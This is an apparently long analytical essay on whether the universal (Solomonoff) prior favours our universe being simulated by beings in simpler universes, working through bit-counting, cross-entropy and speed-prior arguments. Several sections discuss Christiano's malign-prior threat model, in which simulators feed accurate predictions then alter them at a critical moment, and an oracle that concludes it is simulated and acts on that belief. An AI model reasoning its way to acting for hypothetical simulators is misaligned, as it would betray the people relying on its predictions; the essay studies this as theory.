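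Most tests won't shorten the program. A 30-bit test that keeps a millionth of the candidates by weight removes only about 20 bits of choice, so it adds about 10 bits more than it removes. A test of the same length that keeps a trillionth removes about 40 bits, which saves about 10 before counting the bits needed for the loop. A program can gain from testing for a property only if the property is both rare and easy to define.

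The host has its best chance when living things can easily recognise a property that has no short definition. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* considers one such property, intelligence. The researcher Paul Christiano argued that beings in a simple universe, which the post calls Adversaria, might run simulations to influence anyone who makes predictions with the universal prior. The post's author at first rejected this because Adversaria's program, like a direct program, must still point to a particular planet. He changed his mind partly because Adversaria's inhabitants would care only about planets with decision-makers, so they would already exclude dust clouds and the insides of stars.

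According to the post, intelligence should take few extra bits to specify once a program contains Adversaria's laws, because intelligent life evolves there and fills the universe. That saving disappears if Adversaria's laws have to include a definition of intelligence, because a program could then use the definition to point to our planet and leave Adversaria out. The post still expresses doubt that the whole argument works, partly because life may appear so late in Adversaria that specifying the time uses up the saving. Christiano and one of his critics have disputed a similar comparison in which the property to specify is that somebody's predictions are important, rather than that somebody is intelligent.

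Schmidhuber gives a reason why a program that isn't alive might need a lot of extra information to recognise life. He thinks that what counts as life depends on the observer, and assumes that recognising something means relating it to what one already knows. The observer and the living thing must then share information, meaning that a fairly short program could compute either from the other. Creatures that evolved, reproduce and compete already have something in common with other such creatures, but a simple search loop doesn't, so its test for life would have to include the missing information. However, creatures made of moving patterns on a grid may have little in common with us, and could easily mistake our universe for noise.

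However, the search program can use any test that our universe passes and enough others fail, even one that doesn't recognise life. The compression measure that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used to detect self-copying programs is far simpler than a definition of an organism. A test for patterns that copy themselves might exclude nearly all the universes that a test for intelligence would.

On the other hand, 150 bits is very little, less than 19 characters of ordinary program text. Even a crude compression test would take more than that in most languages. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* claims that a very simple program is enough to specify a lawful universe that produces goal-directed beings. If so, the search program has to be extremely short to compete. But the claim covers only the first part of the bits needed to specify the host, which must also contain enough simulating matter, and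 enough of its inhabitants must have the right preference.

### Why the comparison needs a direct description

Ordinary description length counts all programs, including those that work through minds. Suppose that the inhabitants of the 180-bit host have a q of 1/32. The route through them then takes 180 + 10 + 5 = 195 bits, which is 5 fewer than the direct description. The ordinary description length of our physics is then about 195 bits, because that is the length of the shortest program of any kind. If we compared the simulation route with this figure, we would be comparing it with itself, and it could never be shorter by more than a constant. K0 therefore has to leave out programs that depend on the inhabitants' choice to simulate us.

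The boundary between a simple search and an intelligent one isn't perfectly sharp. A program might run a large population of search procedures that copy themselves, vary and compete to find good physical laws. At the start nobody would call them minds, but after long enough some might be as capable as we are, and the mathematics doesn't mark the point at which they become minds. If our laws came out of such a program, whether we counted as simulated would depend on whether the procedures that found them counted as minds. That is a question for the philosophy of mind, and the answer could greatly change the odds that we are simulated.

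A property of the universal prior called dominance limits how much any method of choosing can achieve. Take a computable method that gives each universe, or each string of data, a probability μ(x). The universal prior M gives every x at least a fixed fraction of that probability, or as Schmidhuber (2002) puts it, M exceeds any computable μ save for a constant factor. In bits, Schmidhuber writes this as

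−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + c_μ

The constant c_μ depends on the method but not on x. It is roughly the length of a program that carries out the method, because a random program may begin with that one.

Simulators who choose among possible laws are using some such method. If a program without minds can carry it out in m bits, then our physics has a direct description of about m + log₂(1/q) bits. This can't be less than K0, so

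log₂(1/q) ≥ K0 − m, up to a constant

With K0 at 200, a method that takes 50 bits to write down can't give our physics a q above about 2⁻¹⁵⁰, however ingenious it is. To reach a q of 2⁻¹⁰, the method must take at least 190 bits to write down. The host's laws and the location of its simulating matter also take 190 bits to specify together. For the host to win, its inhabitants must use a method that would take more than 190 bits to write down directly. The host's program doesn't have to include this method, because evolution and culture can produce it from the host's laws.

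Dominance implies only that simulators with simple, easily copied methods won't supply most of the weight the universal prior gives to our physics. The programs of host universes could still supply most of it, because the prior includes them all.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to every method that mathematicians can define. A computer can approach some distributions by revising its answers forever, though no one can tell when an answer is final. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* includes a proof by Hutter that no distribution of this kind dominates all the others. Beings in a computable universe can't use this exception to escape the limit, because they have to choose their simulations after a finite amount of work.

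### Speed, elegance and mathematics

The original case for the third premise was that intelligence makes it easier to construct laws of physics. One objection is that "easier" usually means faster. A good physicist can solve an equation instead of trying billions of possible answers, but the universal prior does not penalise those billions of trials. Insight that only speeds up a search therefore gives no advantage here, although it would give a large one under a prior that penalised running time.

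For intelligence to help, simulators must instead have a reason to stop at our laws. A taste for a particular kind of elegance might give them one, such as a preference for laws that follow from a few symmetries. Much of the form of the Standard Model follows from a short list of symmetries and a list of the particles they act on. A taste for brevity alone would not be enough, because simulators would then spread their effort much as the universal prior does, and our 200-bit laws would again get about 2⁻²⁰⁰ of it.

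A search program could test for symmetries too, but it would first have to define them, along with complex numbers and the other mathematics it needs. Hutter allows one page in ten for the mathematics behind our physics, which would be about 1,600 bits on his lower estimate. A host's inhabitants might develop the same mathematics for their own reasons, without lengthening the host's program.

This is probably the best case for intelligence, because mathematics takes many bits to write down and seems useful to almost anyone. Suppose our physics takes 16,000 bits, 15,000 of which describe mathematics and programming methods that any advanced civilisation would have, and the inhabitants choose the other 1,000 by coin toss. For a host with 1,000-bit laws, d is 15,000 and q is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The host's advantage is then 14,000 bits, minus whatever it loses through c and b.

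But if every civilisation finds this mathematics, a fairly short program might find it too. Schmidhuber notes that, for any set of axioms, a program can list all the theorems in order of the length of their shortest proofs. A program could also search for the definitions that shorten the most proofs, which might well lead to the complex numbers and the theory of symmetry. The direct description of our physics would then need far fewer than 16,000 bits. It would also shrink on a reference machine with mathematics built in, where the inhabitants' knowledge would save almost nothing. The 14,000-bit margin therefore depends on assuming that minds inevitably find the mathematics, but that any program that finds it without minds must be long.

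### The free constants of the Standard Model

Mathematical knowledge doesn't supply the 400 or so bits that specify the measured constants. Neither side needs to specify digits beyond the limits of our measurements, because our observations don't depend on them yet.

A deeper theory might fix the constants. The inhabitants of a host could then calculate them, but so could a direct program. K0 would fall by up to 400 bits, and the simplicity gap would fall with it. The discovery would remove one way that minds might have shortened the description of our physics, so it would, if anything, favour base reality.

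Simulators who live in a universe with our constants could simply measure them. In a comment quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wei Dai supposes that two universes have the same laws but different starting states, and that beings in one of them simulate a planet in the other. Each route's length is then the sum of the shared laws, a starting state and a pointer to the planet or its simulation. He concludes that the simulation carries no significant penalty, provided that such simulators are a fairly common outcome of the laws. Their q could be high because they already know the laws they want. These simulators may be the most capable of finding our physics, but they get no advantage from a simplicity gap, because the host's program also includes all 400 bits of the constants.

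Simulators in a simpler universe might instead choose the constants for what they produce, such as long-lived stars or rich chemistry. Suppose this purpose fixes only 8 of the 20 bits in each constant, because any value within the remaining range works equally well. The simulators then save 160 bits but must still choose the other 240 at random. A search program with a test for the same result also saves 160 bits, minus the length of the test.

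Eight bits per constant is probably too high, given the evidence that large ranges of values allow life when several constants vary together. The simulators' purpose also doesn't narrow down constants that have little effect on the result. The masses of the heaviest particles, which decay almost as soon as they form, seem to matter very little to chemistry. Simulators who wanted chemistry would have no reason to give those particles the masses they have in our universe, or perhaps to include them at all.

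Simulators could fix many more digits by maximising some quantity, such as the amount of carbon. A wide range of constants may permit carbon, but perhaps only one set produces the most. If the simulators adjust the constants until they reach that set, the goal alone determines all 400 bits. Nobody has shown that our constants maximise any such quantity. If someone did, that would be good evidence that something had selected them.

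Even if a goal like the most carbon picked out our physics, that wouldn't show that a mind had done so. The goal is easy to state once a program can run the physics, so a search program could use it without any simulators. Minds would have a larger advantage if the goal were something like the most interesting history, because a search program would need a definition of "interesting", which could take thousands of bits. But civilisations in different universes are much less likely to agree about what is interesting than about what has the most carbon. Each could devote a lot of computation to the histories that interest it and almost none to ours.

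## Disputes over the bits needed to single out a simulated observer

Simulators who have chosen our laws of physics must still choose what to simulate, because the same laws allow a vast number of histories, planets and minds. A simulation can account for what we see only if it contains an observer with exactly our observations. People have debated the number of bits needed to single out that observer in more detail than any other part of the subject, mainly in two long online exchanges. One is about simulators with the same physics as ours, and the other is about Christiano's claim that beings in very simple universes could supply most of the weight that the universal prior gives to certain streams of data.

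### Simulators who share our physics

If the host has our physics, the simplicity gap is zero and nobody has to search for laws. The first exchange was about a newly built AI that wonders whether a civilisation elsewhere is simulating it to see how it behaves. One participant proposed a simple case in which evolved life keeps control of the AI it builds in half of the branches of the quantum multiverse (the many histories that one interpretation of quantum mechanics treats as real). Each civilisation that keeps control then runs two simulations of histories in which the AI takes over. For every two civilisations, there are on average one real AI that takes over and two simulated ones. An AI that knows these figures, and otherwise knows only that it is new and that its makers live on one planet, should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated.

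The AI will soon learn more, such as the strength of gravity on its planet, how many eyes its makers have and its builder's name. Some of these facts may be very unlikely in base reality, because simulators can easily invent a history that physics would hardly ever produce. But the AI can't tell which facts those are. It finds each one equally surprising whether or not it is in a simulation, so the participant concluded that it should stay at 2/3.

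A critic replied that the universal prior gives a different answer. One kind of program runs the quantum multiverse and picks out a branch that contains the AI. Another kind runs the same multiverse, picks out a branch with a spacefaring civilisation, finds a particular simulation there and reads the AI's observations from it. The second kind has an extra step, so it should be longer. The critic expected the objection that there are many more programs of the second kind, and argued that most of them have to select from much later branches, which are exponentially more numerous. Few of those branches would contain a civilisation that ran a simulation with exactly this AI's observations.

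The participant disputed the extra step. To single out the real AI, a program must specify a branch, the planet Earth, and a time and place on Earth. To single out the simulated AI, it must specify a branch, the planet that holds the computer, and a time and place in the simulation, which seems to take about as many bits. The participant also suggested replacing the computer with a distant planet, where life evolves naturally and builds an AI while the civilisation watches from space. It would be strange for the prior to favour the AI on Earth over the one on the distant planet, and it is hard to see why putting the second AI on a computer should change anything.

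The participant seems to be right about the number of steps. The later branches are also less of a problem than they look, because if one branch splits into a thousand of equal weight that all contain the simulation, their weights add up to that of the original branch. The simulation loses weight only through branches that don't contain it and through any extra bits needed to specify a later time.

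A second critic had a better objection, about the choice of what to simulate. This critic accepted that the two addresses might be equally long if the simulators could run only one possible simulation. But if they can choose among 2ᴺ possible simulations, singling out the right one takes another N bits. The critic identified N as the cross-entropy between the simulators' choices and the histories that physics produces.

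### Cross-entropy and the choice of a history

Let p(x) be the probability that physics produces a history x, and let g(x) be the share of their simulations that the simulators give to it. The cross-entropy is

H(p, g) = −Σ p(x) log₂ g(x)

where the sum runs over all histories. It is the average number of bits needed to pick a history out of the simulators' collection when physics decides which history we are looking for. If the simulators choose histories exactly as often as physics produces them, g equals p and the formula gives the entropy of p, written H(p). Any mismatch makes the cross-entropy larger than that.

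A program that runs our physics directly also has to pick out our history, which takes H(p) bits on average. The fair penalty for the simulation is therefore only the excess, H(p, g) − H(p), rather than the whole cross-entropy H(p, g).

A small example, which neither side gave, shows how much this can matter. Suppose physics can produce eight histories in which an AI takes over, each with probability 1/8. The simulators can't work out which eight they are, so they spread their simulations evenly over 1,024 histories that look plausible to them, including the eight. The entropy is 3 bits and the cross-entropy is 10 bits, an excess of 7 bits. Suppose also that there are two simulated AIs for each real one. An AI whose history is one of the eight then has a real weight of 1/8 and a simulated weight of 2/1,024, so the odds that it is simulated are 1 to 64. If the simulators had known which eight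 histories to run, the odds would have been 2 to 1.

The participant could accept this arithmetic and still defend 2/3. An AI that sees a plausible history doesn't know whether it is one of the eight. Given what the AI knows, the chance that physics produces this history is 8 in 1,024, and if it does, the real weight is 1/8. The expected real weight is therefore 1/1,024, against a simulated weight of 2/1,024, so the odds of being simulated are again 2 to 1. Two thirds of all the AIs are simulated, and nearly all of those have histories that physics never produces.

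So the two sides were describing different reasoners. The answer of 2/3 is right for a reasoner that can't calculate which histories physics produces, and for any reasoner whose simulators copy the probabilities of physics. The much lower answer is right for a reasoner that has unlimited computing power and finds its own history among those physics produces.

The second critic tried to extend the lower answer to ordinary reasoners. The hypothesis that we live some 13 billion years after an orderly beginning would explain our observations in very few bits, if such a beginning really leads to them. We can't do the calculation to check, but no other hypothesis comes close, so we assume that the calculation would confirm it. Minds with no orderly past would be mistaken if they reasoned this way, but the critic argued that this is harmless because such minds don't exist. The critic called this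 approach an inelegant hack and added that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe ought to reason.

That defence works less well when there are simulators. In the example, physics never produces 1,016 of the 1,024 simulated histories, and the AIs in them exist because somebody runs them. If these AIs all assume that checking would confirm their past, they are all wrong, and they outnumber the real AIs by almost two to one. The exchange ended without agreement, after both sides had offered to bet $100 on what judges would decide.

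The simplicity argument uses the universal prior, which compares complete programs regardless of how much computation they need. It also assumes that the direct description of our physics produces exactly what we observe. Under those conditions the excess bits count in full, and their number can grow very quickly. Suppose a history has 1,000 independent yes-or-no details. Physics makes one answer 90 percent likely for each, but the simulators treat both answers as equally likely. The excess is then about 0.53 bits per detail, or 531 bits in total. The simulators would have to run about 10¹⁶⁰ simulations for each real case to make up for it.

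Simulators can avoid this by using the laws of physics to generate the history. The second critic compared the problem to a gas that started in one corner of a chamber and has long since spread out. Someone who makes up a plausible arrangement of the spread-out gas is choosing from far more arrangements than could have come from that corner. Making up an arrangement for ten minutes earlier and running the laws forward hardly helps. To match the probabilities of physics, a simulator must start with the gas in the corner, which for a universe means starting at or near the big bang. Simulators who share our physics could also observe real civilisations, as in the distant-planet case, or rerun a recorded history.

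*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a comment by Wei Dai that faces the same difficulty. A civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of one planet must have picked that planet, and its universe's starting state, from all the others it might have simulated. Wei Dai's calculation has no separate term for this choice, so the pointer to the simulation has to include it. A trillion simulations give the civilisation only about 40 bits to cover a wide range of starting states.

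For a host with simpler physics, the third premise therefore has to cover our history as well as our laws. If the host's inhabitants simulate our universe from its beginning, including its random events, the excess is zero and the choice of laws is the only obstacle. If they instead start with a planet that already has cities and fossils, the excess is no longer zero.

### Christiano's argument about output channels

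The derivation of the odds formula assumed that programs pick places in a universe evenly, so a simulation gets weight in proportion to the matter it uses. Christiano's argument drops this assumption in a way that favours simulators. A program that predicts a stream of data must run a universe and turn part of it into a string of bits. The part it reads and the rule for reading it make up the output channel. For the data from a camera on Earth, the direct program needs a rule that finds one device on one planet and interprets its electrical signals. In the Game of Life, the rule might read a particular cell once every thousand steps.

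The inhabitants of a simple universe could simulate our world, work out what the camera records, and write the same bits in a place that a very short rule can pick out. One such simulation could then outweigh a huge number of simulations in ordinary places. In Christiano's argument, the inhabitants do this to influence anyone who makes important decisions with the universal prior. They supply correct data for a long time, then change it at a critical moment. Whether we are simulated depends only on the first step, in which they reproduce the data correctly.

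*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes four programs that could predict what somebody will type. The first simulates the person and their surroundings, the second the whole Earth, the third our universe from the beginning, and the fourth another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Simulating our whole universe probably takes fewer bits than simulating Earth, because the universe had a simpler starting state. But the third program probably also needs a very complicated rule to find the typing within the universe, so the fourth could be shorter overall.

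In bits, the comparison comes to this:

direct program: K0 + the rule for reading this camera

host program: KU + the easiest channel the inhabitants control + log₂(1/w) + log₂ n

Here w is the probability that the inhabitants take up the project, and n is the number of data streams they copy, assuming they divide their effort evenly among the streams. Suppose the two sets of laws are equally long, reading the camera takes 300 bits, the easiest channel takes 40, w is 1 percent and n is a trillion. The host program then needs 40 + 7 + 40 = 87 bits beyond its laws, which makes it 213 bits shorter than the direct program. These figures are illustrative, but they show why Christiano considers the comparison very lopsided. He thinks a camera built by people who gave no thought to how a program might read their universe will nearly always be harder to read than something designed for the purpose.

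The small n comes from the anthropic update. The inhabitants have reason to copy only the streams on which somebody bases an important decision. They can also ignore anyone whose reference machine makes the inhabitants' universe look complicated, since that universe would have little weight under that machine. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits, and that about one decision in a thousand is important enough, which saves another 10.

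The same post argues that the observations of somebody who uses the universal prior for an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information. Since the post allows at most 1,000 bytes for a universe with intelligent inhabitants, almost the whole megabyte would be left for describing inhabitants with the right interests. But the direct program can use the same megabyte, so the total is little help in determining which program is shorter. The post admits that its estimate may reflect reasoning in the wrong order.

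### Whether inhabitants can find a channel

One critic of Christiano thought that the inhabitants could never know how to get their message into the machine's output. A Turing machine with a separate output tape writes to the tape but never reads it, so nothing on the tape affects the world that the machine runs. The inhabitants may discover all of their physics and still have no evidence about the rule for output. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. The critic imagined a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". There are 3⁸⁰ possible sets of instructions, so guessing the whole set correctly takes about 127 bits, however intelligent the inhabitants are.

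Christiano accepted that the inhabitants couldn't know the output rule but denied that it mattered, because the universal prior includes every combination of their physics with an output rule. The inhabitants therefore live in all of those programs at once, and they only need some of the programs to read what they have built. If they encode a 1 as one kind of light signal and a program reads that signal as a 0, the program prints the wrong string and is ruled out, while another program with the opposite rule prints the right one. Specifying the right code takes one bit, and a program that reads a camera needs that bit too.

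They can also use many channels at once. Christiano's examples include arranging star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, controlling the highest-energy events in the universe, and building a quadrillion cameras. By contrast, a data file in a Game of Life universe would be an irregular pattern of cells drifting across the grid, and a program would need many extra instructions to follow it.

Christiano has the better argument on this point. A program's length depends on how many bits it takes to read what the inhabitants built, and their uncertainty when they built it adds no bits. The critic later conceded that the inhabitants can make a particular string of 1,000 bits slightly more likely to appear in the output by writing it down somewhere in their world, but still thought this gave them very little control.

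The critic's doubts about motive are harder to answer. If the inhabitants have only a minute chance of affecting anything, sensible ones may not bother. Christiano replied that they could act with a probability of 1 percent, which would lower their weight by less than 7 bits, and that they might have enough weight to absorb the loss. If their programs are 1,000 times as probable as the direct one, they have 99.9 percent of the total, and halving their weight only reduces this to 99.8 percent. Acting 1 percent of the time would still leave them with about 91 percent. The critic objected that Christiano kept replacing reasonable behaviour with coin tosses, losing a few bits each time, until the inhabitants' intelligence contributed hardly anything to the result. The objection also applies to the third premise, which relies on that contribution.

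Another critic argued that a universe's inhabitants probably can't control its simplest channels. The most natural way to read a grid may be to start with the first live cell at the first step, long before anyone exists to control it. In our own universe, the most natural place to read may be too far away for us ever to influence. Christiano answered that a camera isn't a natural channel either, and doesn't exist until late in its universe's history, so the comparison depends on which of the two awkward channels takes fewer bits. The critic asked why one would take fewer, and Christiano's main reasons were the inhabitants' freedom to pick the least awkward channel and the anthropic update.

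The same critic argued that computing power would limit the inhabitants even though the universal prior ignores running time. They would have to simulate many universes to find the streams they cared about, and might prefer to use their resources for something else. They would also be too slow for some channels. A computer built inside the video game Minecraft can run Minecraft, but more slowly than the outer game runs, and inhabitants of a grid would similarly struggle to produce a new bit of our data at every step.

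Christiano answered that the inhabitants could do the calculation once and then broadcast the results on many channels. But he conceded that reproducing our data might require an exact simulation of our history, which could take a great deal of computation. If so, he said, the actual universal prior might not give such beings much weight once it took account of real data. This critic eventually agreed with him about the channels, but the concession matters for the simulation argument because inhabitants can't use a convenient channel unless they can work out what to write on it, and they face the same choice among histories as simulators who share our physics.

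### Writing the anthropic update directly

The first of these critics also argued that a program might make the anthropic update without any inhabitants, by sampling only strings from the universal prior that matter to somebody's important decisions. Singling out our data stream would take the same number of bits from this restricted set as from the set that the inhabitants copy, so those bits cancel, leaving only the bits needed to get to the restricted set. The critic gave rough guesses for each requirement, with ranges meant to cover half of the plausible results of thinking about it for another hour.

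| Requirement | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent inhabitants appear | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The output hasn't already begun | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| They guess well about a channel they can control | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to output the restricted set | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to change the data at a critical moment | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| **Direct program for the restricted set** | **30 bits** | **18–100** |

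The inhabitants' requirements add up to 96 bits, so on these guesses the direct program is shorter by 66 bits. The simulation argument doesn't require the inhabitants to change the data, and dropping that requirement reduces the difference to 61 bits. During the discussion the critic also lowered the guess for the channel from 40 bits to 25, which leaves 46. That is still a factor of about 70 trillion in probability, but nobody calculated any of the figures from an actual program. The guess for the channel alone has a range several times as wide as the difference between the critic's two answers.

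Christiano thought this was the wrong comparison. A direct program of this kind must scan many universes and recognise important predictions. A program that can scan universes could instead look for whatever pattern is easiest to recognise, and the inhabitants could deliberately produce that pattern. He found it hard to imagine a test for important predictions that had no simpler counterpart of this kind. The critic doubted that the counterpart was much simpler, because the program would have to recognise that a pattern was deliberate, interpret it as a string of bits and handle cases where it found several. The critic's first impression was that the two tests were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

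The direct program must also specify whose predictions count. Christiano pointed out elsewhere that it can't just contain a definition of the relevant universal prior, because there are many reference machines and specifying the right one would use up the bits the direct program saves. It would have to refer to whichever prior the people in the simulated world use. It isn't easy to write a short program that does this, whereas the inhabitants of the simulating universe can find out which prior it is by looking.

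This again compares a host with a search program, but the property to recognise is now "somebody's important prediction". If the critic is right, the search program needs fewer bits and we are more likely to be in base reality. Importance to a decision-maker may be harder to define than the amount of carbon in a universe, which would favour Christiano, but neither he nor the critic wrote down a program for either side.

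### One observer among many

A separate comparison of physics with simulators gave more weight to the number of bits needed to single out an observer. Its author expected to show that the universal prior was safe from this kind of influence, but concluded the opposite after doing the calculations.

A person who receives 10 million bits of sensory information per second accumulates about 10¹⁶ bits in 80 years. Describing the state of every electron on Earth would take about 10⁵¹ bits, so a program can't save space by including that description. A much shorter program would run the entire universe from its laws, which might take a few hundred bits, and then find the observer. A simple computer's design might take a few thousand bits to describe, and a human body about 10⁸ bits of working DNA. The program must also distinguish the observer from others with the same design but different memories.

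A commenter thought this last step would take few bits. The observable universe contains about 10¹⁸⁵ of the smallest volumes that physicists consider meaningful, and its age is roughly 10⁶² of the corresponding units of time, so specifying a place and a moment takes about 800 bits. The author agreed for a universe with a single history, but replied that in a quantum universe a program also has to specify the branch. Listening to a Geiger counter for a few years could add 10⁸ bits of random events to a person's memory.

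The simulators' program can skip much of this if they care about only a few observers. If only one person in eight billion uses the universal prior and the simulators care only about such people, they save the 33 bits needed to pick out that person by number. They save nothing if everybody uses it equally often. The author concluded that the first person to use the prior for a momentous decision would be very exposed, but that this matters little in practice because nobody can compute the prior.

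The quantum branches weaken this conclusion. The first user exists in a vast number of branches with slightly different memories, and an interest in first users doesn't determine which version the simulators run. A program that singles out the user through the simulation still needs bits to specify the random events, just as the direct program does. It saves only the bits that separate users from other people, which are far fewer than the total needed to single out one stream of memories.

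*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* traces the simulators' advantage to an oddity in the prior itself. We take for granted that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it, and so receives its data through some sense organ or instrument. The universal prior does not include this assumption, so extra bits are needed to specify that the data come from a living thing or a machine. Simulators in Adversaria, the post's simple universe, gain their advantage by saving bits at this step. A prior that already included the anthropic update would remove this part of the advantage. The post compares the reasoning to an argument that God must exist because it is surprising to be a thinking being instead of a rock, and a creator who thinks would take an interest in other thinkers.

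The post still tentatively suggests that the universal prior isn't badly affected in practice. One reason is that Adversaria's inhabitants must intervene at some point to gain anything, and moments worth choosing become rarer over time. Each such moment that passes without an intervention is evidence against simulators who would have acted then. Wei Dai replies that the simulators can stop a simulation after interfering with it and use the computer to start another from an untouched copy, so their total weight doesn't fall. The lack of interventions is no evidence against simulators who only want to watch.

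### Whether the simulators can predict us

In 2024 a sceptic asked whether the discussion rested on a confusion. No algorithm can compute the universal prior, so beings in a computable universe can't simulate a world where somebody uses it. At best they can simulate a world where somebody uses an approximation, and influencing the real prior may not let them influence the approximation. If the approximation includes their own universe among its programs, they also have to simulate themselves. The simulated copy always runs more slowly than they do, so by the time it reaches the decisive moment, that moment may be in their own past.

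Several people replied that prediction doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can often guess which colleague a government will trust without simulating the government. If each member of a group knows a different set of facts about a pyramid, a good geometer can work out which of them can calculate its volume without modelling anybody's thoughts.

The sceptic answered that approximations can fail completely even when each error is small. The layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing is very thin, but a calculation that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Approximation might fail in a similar way for a universe that contains an approximate copy of itself, which contains a rougher copy, and so on. One respondent pointed to chess programs, which can choose good moves while treating the moves far ahead as random. Rough treatment of the deeper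 levels is therefore sometimes good enough, though chess has fixed rules and a clear goal.

The simulation argument largely escapes this objection. Simulators who want to reproduce our ordinary observations have to run our physics, which is possible if our physics is computable, and they needn't simulate anyone who consults an uncomputable prior. But making decisions with the universal prior was supposed to be what made us stand out. Hardly anyone on Earth has even tried to do this, so the 30 to 40 bits from the anthropic update are not available for people like us, and some other interest in our world would have to replace them. The replies also support Critch's view that civilisations can learn about each other without running simulations.

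### The argument without the universal prior

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that the universal prior isn't essential to Christiano's reasoning. The post describes an oracle, a machine that predicts the results of decisions, whose advice a civilisation will follow in a crisis. Beings elsewhere have a reason to simulate such moments, and simulating only the oracle and what it observes takes few resources. There may be millions of these simulations for each real crisis, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

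People who consult the oracle need not agree with it that they are simulated. A farmer whose land the oracle has signed away protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed beyond the one sentence it heard him say. Two parties to the same conversation can have different probabilities of being simulated because the simulators singled out only one of them.

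According to the post, the universal prior is needed only when the universe is infinite, because the ratio of infinitely many real oracles to infinitely many simulated ones is meaningless until they are assigned weights. In the finite version, the simulators have large universes and run many simulations, whereas under the universal prior they have simple universes and may run a single simulation in a place with a very short description. The author finds it natural to give more weight to simpler universes but strange to do the same for moments that are easier to point to. A friend who accepts the idea once remarked that humanity must have benefited from creating the hottest object in the known universe, since this made us easier to find. A commenter noted that cosmic rays reach about 100,000 times the energy of particles in our largest collider, so creating that object may not have made us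 easier to find.

The post also says that it hardly matters whether very simple universes contain life, because the argument can rely instead on simulators in universes like ours who run more simulations. That may be enough to support a worry about oracles, but it gives up much of the simplicity argument, since simulators in a universe like ours have no simplicity gap. They must make up for any excess cross-entropy by running more simulations, and how many they can run depends on computers that obey the same physics as ours. The first premise is then easy to satisfy, because we already know of one universe like ours with intelligent life, and the third no longer requires anyone to discover our laws. The resulting argument is close to Bostrom's original, and accepting it gives a reader no particular reason to think that our simulators live in a simpler universe.

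## Whether running time should count, and what our physics suggests

Under the universal prior, a simpler host keeps its advantage no matter how long its inhabitants take to evolve and simulate us. But a better prior might also account for how long a program has to run, as noted with the rough list of premises.

### Priors with a running-time penalty

The computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a measure of complexity that counts running time as well as program length. The complexity of a string x, written Kt(x), is the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t over all programs p that produce x, where |p| is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time therefore increases the sum by 1, as much as adding one bit to the program.

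Suppose a 200-bit direct description of our physics takes 2⁶⁰ steps to run, and a 180-bit host program takes 2¹⁰⁰. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to each program's length gives totals of 260 and 280 bits. The host program is 20 bits shorter but about a trillion times slower, so the direct description's total is 20 bits lower.

We can turn this measure into a prior by giving each program the weight 2 to the power of minus its length, divided by the number of steps it takes. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proposed this in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* as a variant of Schmidhuber's earlier "speed prior", which is defined by a random procedure. We toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, we allow 2ⁱ steps of computing. We then run a program whose bits come from further tosses, halving the remaining allowance every time the program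 reads another bit. The prior probability of a string is the chance that the output starts with it. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) illustrates the idea with a monkey at a keyboard that has to type a time limit before the program.

In Schmidhuber's procedure, an extra bit lowers a program's weight twice, because a coin toss has to produce the right bit and because the bit halves the time available. Filan and colleagues prove that each program's weight is 2^(−2 × length) divided by the number of steps it runs, up to a constant factor. A simplicity gap of 20 bits then counts as 40, but so do 20 bits needed to specify a location. The calculations below are original and use the simpler variant, which counts length once.

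### The effect on the odds

Let T0 be the number of steps that the direct description takes to produce our observations, and TU the number that the host's program takes. The odds of simulation become

2ᵈ × c × b × q × (T0 / TU)

If the host route is 10³⁰ times slower, it loses about 100 bits, which a 20-bit gap can't make up for. Even if all the host's matter ran our physics, the odds would be about 1 to 10²⁴, and if a millionth of it did, they would be 1 to 10³⁰. Counting the gap double, as in Schmidhuber's version, only improves the first of these odds to about 1 to 10¹⁸. The argument could still work with a much milder penalty. If we divided the weight by the fifth root of the number of steps, a host route 10³⁰ times slower would lose only 20 bits, which the gap would cancel.

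A slowdown of this size is easy to reach, because the program has to run the whole host, including everything outside the computer that simulates us. Suppose the simulators run our physics once, their hardware accounts for a share s of all the steps in the host's history up to that point, and each step of our physics takes e steps of the host's. Then TU/T0 is e/s, and the odds are 2ᵈ × s²/e. Unused matter now lowers the odds twice, because it makes the simulation harder to locate and because the program has to run it. If s is one millionth and there is no overhead (e = 1), even odds require a gap of 40 bits instead of 20. If s is 10⁻²⁰ and e is ten billion, the slowdown is 10³⁰ and even odds require a gap of about 166 bits.

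Counting running time also penalizes programs that wait for life to appear by chance. If a replicator in the Game of Life needs an exact arrangement of 10,000 cells, a random grid must have about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells to contain one, and updating them all once adds 10,000 bits for running time. A program could write the replicator into the starting pattern instead, but that would add 10,000 bits to its length. Either choice uses up most of the gap, which is no more than 16,000 bits by Hutter's lower estimate, unless our own universe also takes an enormous time to run.

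The penalty on running time hardly affects Bostrom's version of the argument. If the host universe has our physics and its inhabitants simulate people when it is twice as old as our universe is now, the program that runs the host takes only a few times as long as one that runs our universe directly. The simulators' computer adds almost nothing to the work of running everything around it.

A running-time penalty helps the third premise in one way, because insight that only speeds up a search for our laws now saves bits. The penalty is 200 bits for a program that tests 2²⁰⁰ candidate laws, but inhabitants who find the right one after a billion attempts add only about 30 bits for those attempts. However, the inhabitants' universe must also be compared with a program that contains our laws without searching for them, and running that universe will usually take more time than their insight saves.

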